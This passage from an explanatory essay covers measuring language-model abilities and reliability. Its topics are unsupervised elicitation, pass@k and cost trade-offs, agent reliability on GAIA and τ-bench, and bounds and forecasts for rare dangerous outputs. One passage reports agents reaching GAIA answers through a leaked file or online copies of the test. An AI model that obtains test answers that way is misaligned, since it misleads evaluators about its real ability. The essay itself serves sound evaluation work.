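Every test so far depends on someone knowing the right answers. Filan's participants didn't know them because they knew no Greek, and nobody will know them for questions beyond human expertise. So researchers have developed methods that try to elicit correct answers from a model without labelled examples. One trains a probe to give opposite, confident scores to a statement and its negation. Another has the model label a set of examples, then label the same examples again after seeing its first labels.

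Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that unsupervised elicitation methods have looked good partly because the test data were convenient. In the usual data, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, about half of the examples are true, and every one has a definite answer. They built data sets that break each of these conditions, and no method did well on all the data sets.

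A method without labels will find whatever the model represents most strongly, which may not be truth. When researchers added a character who agreed with one of two proposed solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

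Unbalanced data also caused problems. The task was to rank harmful sequences of computer commands below safe ones, using training examples that were 99% or 100% safe. The researchers measured how often a safe sequence outranked a harmful one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task scored 0.87 with a 70B model but only 0.67 with an 8B model. No other method exceeded 0.75. The researchers also tested questions with no definite answer by mixing political opinions with mathematics problems. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

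Even these results may overstate how well the methods work. A probe trained without labels gives scores but doesn't indicate which end of the scale means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction scored better, which requires knowing the right answers. Nobody could do this in real use, and a probe pointing the wrong way would give equally confident scores. Nobody would notice the error either, since the methods are most useful where their output can't be checked.

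### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Ability absent, successes are luck | Ability present but rarely used | Ability covers only some cases | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio against chance | Successes at the chance rate | Above chance on most questions | Well above chance on some questions, at chance on others | Educated guesses; a lenient grader |
| Fresh variants | Chance rate on every version | Similar low rate on every version | High on some versions, at chance on others | Harder numbers; scores that require every version to be right |
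| Another task | Chance rate in every task | Much higher in some task | Same cases fail in every task | An easier task; clues in the options |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples | Slow, like a model known to lack the ability | Fast, and on all kinds of case | Fast only on the covered cases | Format, shared patterns or memorised answers; unsuitable examples |
| Changing activations | No systematic improvement | Success becomes common | Success becomes common only on the covered cases | Supplying the answer; missing where the model keeps it |

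## Which metric suits which decision

The right metric for a company depends on how much harm an error would do, how many attempts the company can make, and whether it has a grader that can pick out the successes. These facts also determine whether the company should use the model for the task, so using the same model for the same kind of task can be right for one company and a mistake for another.

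Suppose nobody checks the answers, a right one is worth $V$ and a wrong one costs $C$. Using the model pays off on average only if $pV$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means

$$p>\frac{C}{V+C}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model has to be right more than half the time to be worth using. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time, and if it does 999 times as much, more than 99.9%. If a grader rejects every wrong answer, a failure only means running the model again, so a success probability of 0.1% can be enough.

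### Discovery with a reliable checker

A mathematician with a proof checker, or a programmer with thorough tests, needs one success and can throw the failures away. Pass@k, at the largest k they can afford, estimates how many of their problems they will solve. It doesn't include the price, though. If an attempt costs $c$ and checking it costs $h$, then someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds will pay on average

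$$\frac{c+h}{p}$$

The table compares two imaginary models on one problem.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.1% | 5% |
| Cost per attempt | 2 cents | 2 dollars |
| Average attempts per success | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cost per success with a free automatic checker | 20 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Cost per success if a person checks each attempt for 5 dollars | 5,020 dollars | 140 dollars |

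The large model has the higher pass@k at every k, but with an automatic checker the small model finds a solution for half the money on average. A fair comparison gives both models the same budget. Twenty dollars buys 1,000 attempts from the small model, with a 63% chance of at least one success, or 10 attempts from the large model, with a 40% chance. If a person has to read every attempt, the small model is impractical because it needs far more attempts per success. It also depends more on an accurate grader, because false passes make up a larger share of the accepted answers when real successes are rare.

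These averages assume that $p$ is above zero, but nobody knows whether that is true of an unsolved problem. Deciding when to give up requires some idea of how $p$ varies across similar problems. If it follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the expected success probability after $n$ failures is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+n)$, and another attempt is worth making while that probability times the value of a solution exceeds the cost of the attempt. If a solution is worth 1,000 dollars and each attempt costs 2 dollars, the limit under a uniform prior ($\alpha=\beta=1$) is about 500 failures. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, which describes a collection with many nearly impossible problems, it is about 50.

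### Agents that work unsupervised

When an agent issues refunds by itself, no one screens out its failures before they take effect. If its errors are small and the losses simply add up, the company needs to know the failure rate. An agent that is right 99% of the time will make about 10 mistakes in 1,000 requests. If a single error could be a disaster, the company needs to know the chance of at least one error. Assuming that errors are independent, that chance over 1,000 different requests is 63% for an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, and 1% for one that is right 99.999% of the time.

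Some failures are also easier to live with than others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions;
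- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, which covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers dropped 24 with known errors. Each agent ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

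The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Across the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Readers can compare models within one family on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

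| Test and model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Reliability looks nearly flat partly because the score starts so high, so it is fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall each model removed. On GAIA, the newer model cut failures by 61% and the shortfall in reliability by 38%. On τ-bench, the cuts were 53% and 50%. Consistency improved least on both tests. The same model's reliability can also differ a lot between tests. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

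The components need some care too. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs, the consistency of its outcomes is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score for a task is 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 1 again if none do. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the weakest agent, with an accuracy of 12.9%, scores 0.84, the same as three agents with accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2%. They want the measure to work this way because a company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails. But a company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs either accuracy alongside consistency or pass^k, which is high only when the agent succeeds consistently.

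The predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would score the same as its accuracy, so some of the gain in predictability comes from accuracy alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.80 on GAIA, but it would have scored 0.84 if it had reported its average accuracy, 79%, as its confidence every time. By this measure, a user would do better to assume that average than to rely on the agent's stated confidence.

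### How many clean runs are enough

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier draft, argue that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before their unpredictability stops mattering. Showing that an agent has reached such a level takes a lot of testing. If each run fails with probability $p$, setting the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives

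$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an event never happens in $n$ independent attempts, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An agent thus needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and 300,000 to support 99.999%.

A perfect score on all 130 τ-bench runs in Rabanser's study would only put the failure rate below 2.3%, and even that bound is too low because the runs repeat the same 26 tasks. For estimating what share of airline tasks of this kind the agent can't do, $n$ is 26 and the bound is about 11%, and more runs of the same tasks would not lower it.

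Companies can accept a weaker guarantee when a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability. The reviewer acts as the grader, and the calculation should include the cost of checking, as it did for the small model.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

For a test of dangerous abilities, where success is the unwanted outcome, the suitable metric is pass@k, with k at least as large as the number of attempts a determined user could make. Even if pass@1 is only 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If a million people try once each, about 1,000 of them will succeed.

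Even if a tester sees no dangerous answers, a user who makes as many attempts may still be likely to get one. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts without a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ of about 0.3%. In the worst case, where $p$ equals that bound, another 1,000 attempts would produce at least one dangerous answer 95% of the time. Starting from a uniform prior on $p$, the chance is about 50%. To show with 95% confidence that a user with $k$ attempts has at most a 5% chance of getting a dangerous answer, a tester needs about $58k$ attempts without one, or 58,000 if the user has 1,000 attempts.

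The bound also holds only for the prompt and settings tested. If each attempt uses a different prompt drawn from some collection, the bound applies to the average success probability over that collection, and a particular prompt can still have a much higher one. Low rates in such tests often come from refusals, so they are poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. Testing for that requires elicitation, such as fine-tuning.

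Pass@k can also overstate the danger, because it counts a success even if the user wouldn't recognise it. Filan's participants, for example, had answers in Ancient Greek that they couldn't check. Someone asking for dangerous technical help can recognise a refusal but may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A developer would be unwise to rely on that, since some users will have the expertise or the means to check.

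### Forecasting rare outcomes from few attempts

Testers can rarely run as many attempts as all of a model's users will make, but they can estimate how $p$ varies between questions and calculate pass@k from that. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* fits a beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each question, choosing the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. The chance of no success in $k$ attempts is then $B(\alpha,\beta+k)/B(\alpha,\beta)$, where $B$ is again the beta function, and pass@k is one minus this chance. For large $k$, the share of questions still unsolved shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, so a small error in $\alpha$ can cause a large error in the forecast. Ten times as many attempts halve that share if $\alpha$ is 0.3, but reduce it by only a fifth if $\alpha$ is 0.1.

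The researchers tested the method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and requests for harmful content. They used at most 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 10,000. The usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The new method came closest to the measured values, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

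They also changed which problems get the attempts. The next attempt always goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and among those to the one with the fewest attempts. This makes sense because pass@1,000 is practically 100% whether $p$ is 25% or 75%, so measuring easy problems precisely is a waste. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the ideal number of attempts at a problem is proportional to

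$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$$

which is largest when $p=1/(2k)$. To predict pass@1,000, the most useful problems to sample are those that the model solves about once in 2,000 attempts. Nobody knows in advance which ones those are, and the researchers could show a separate benefit from their sampling rule only on simulated data.

This method predicts what happens with more attempts at the same questions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what happens when users ask new ones. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. For each question they measured the probability that the model shows some unwanted behaviour, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for large $n$

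$$-\log Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-\gamma}$$

with constants $A$ and $\gamma$, which the researchers estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one question in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so one question in 10,000 should reach $10^{-2}$, and one in 100,000 should reach 10%. A test of 1,000 questions would probably show no unwanted answer at all, yet it would contain a warning.

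Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest probability of an unwanted answer to any single question. The behaviour frequency is the share of questions for which that probability exceeds some threshold, which is Cover@τ applied to an unwanted behaviour. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted answer when users ask every question once, which resembles pass@k with a new question for each attempt. The aggregate risk can be high even when no single question is likely to produce an unwanted answer.

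For the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific answer, which takes much less compute than sampling. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

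The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, which is closer to real use, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst question would produce the behaviour on more than half of attempts.

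All of this assumes that future questions resemble the tested ones. People who want to misuse a model will adapt their questions to it, which Jones and colleagues did not study. They also checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while widely used models answer billions of questions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a simpler formula for unseen questions. If a share $F(\tau)$ of test questions have a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new questions exceeds $\tau$ is

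$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If 1% of questions exceed the threshold, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. But if no test question exceeds it, $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the formula gives zero risk for any $n$. Forecasting risks that never appeared in the test therefore requires an extrapolation like Jones's. The paper checked its forecasts on 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the resulting 7,725 as the test set and the rest as the new questions. If paraphrases of the same question were in both sets, the new questions were more similar to the test questions than real users' questions would be.

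### What an evaluation should report

The most useful figures to report from an evaluation are the numbers of attempts and successes on each question. A reader can use these counts to calculate pass@k and pass^k, apply the rule of three to questions with no successes, and fit a distribution to forecast results for more attempts than were made.

The evaluation should report the exact prompt, how many prompts the researchers tried, and whether they chose the final prompt using separate questions. It should also give the model version, the temperature, the limit on answer length and the tools available. Access to the web can matter as much as any of these. When Princeton University audited its software for GAIA, it found that agents could reach the correct answers through a file in their working directory or through copies of the test online. Princeton blocked both before publishing the final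 results.

Readers also need to know how the grader works, how often it accepts wrong answers and how often a guesser would pass. The report should include the scoring formula too. An early version of Rabanser's consistency measure scored a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, so four successes in five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Outside readers found the mistake because they could see the formula.

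For the model that solved a problem 5 times in 100, a full account might include the exact prompt used for all 100 attempts and the settings, which were temperature 0.8 and no tools. It would also include the fact that the answer was a whole number from 1 to 1,000, so a blind guess would be right 0.1% of the time, and that a mathematician who read the five successful attempts found sound reasoning in four. Based on that account, someone with a proof checker would use the model, while someone who needs an unsupervised agent would reject it.
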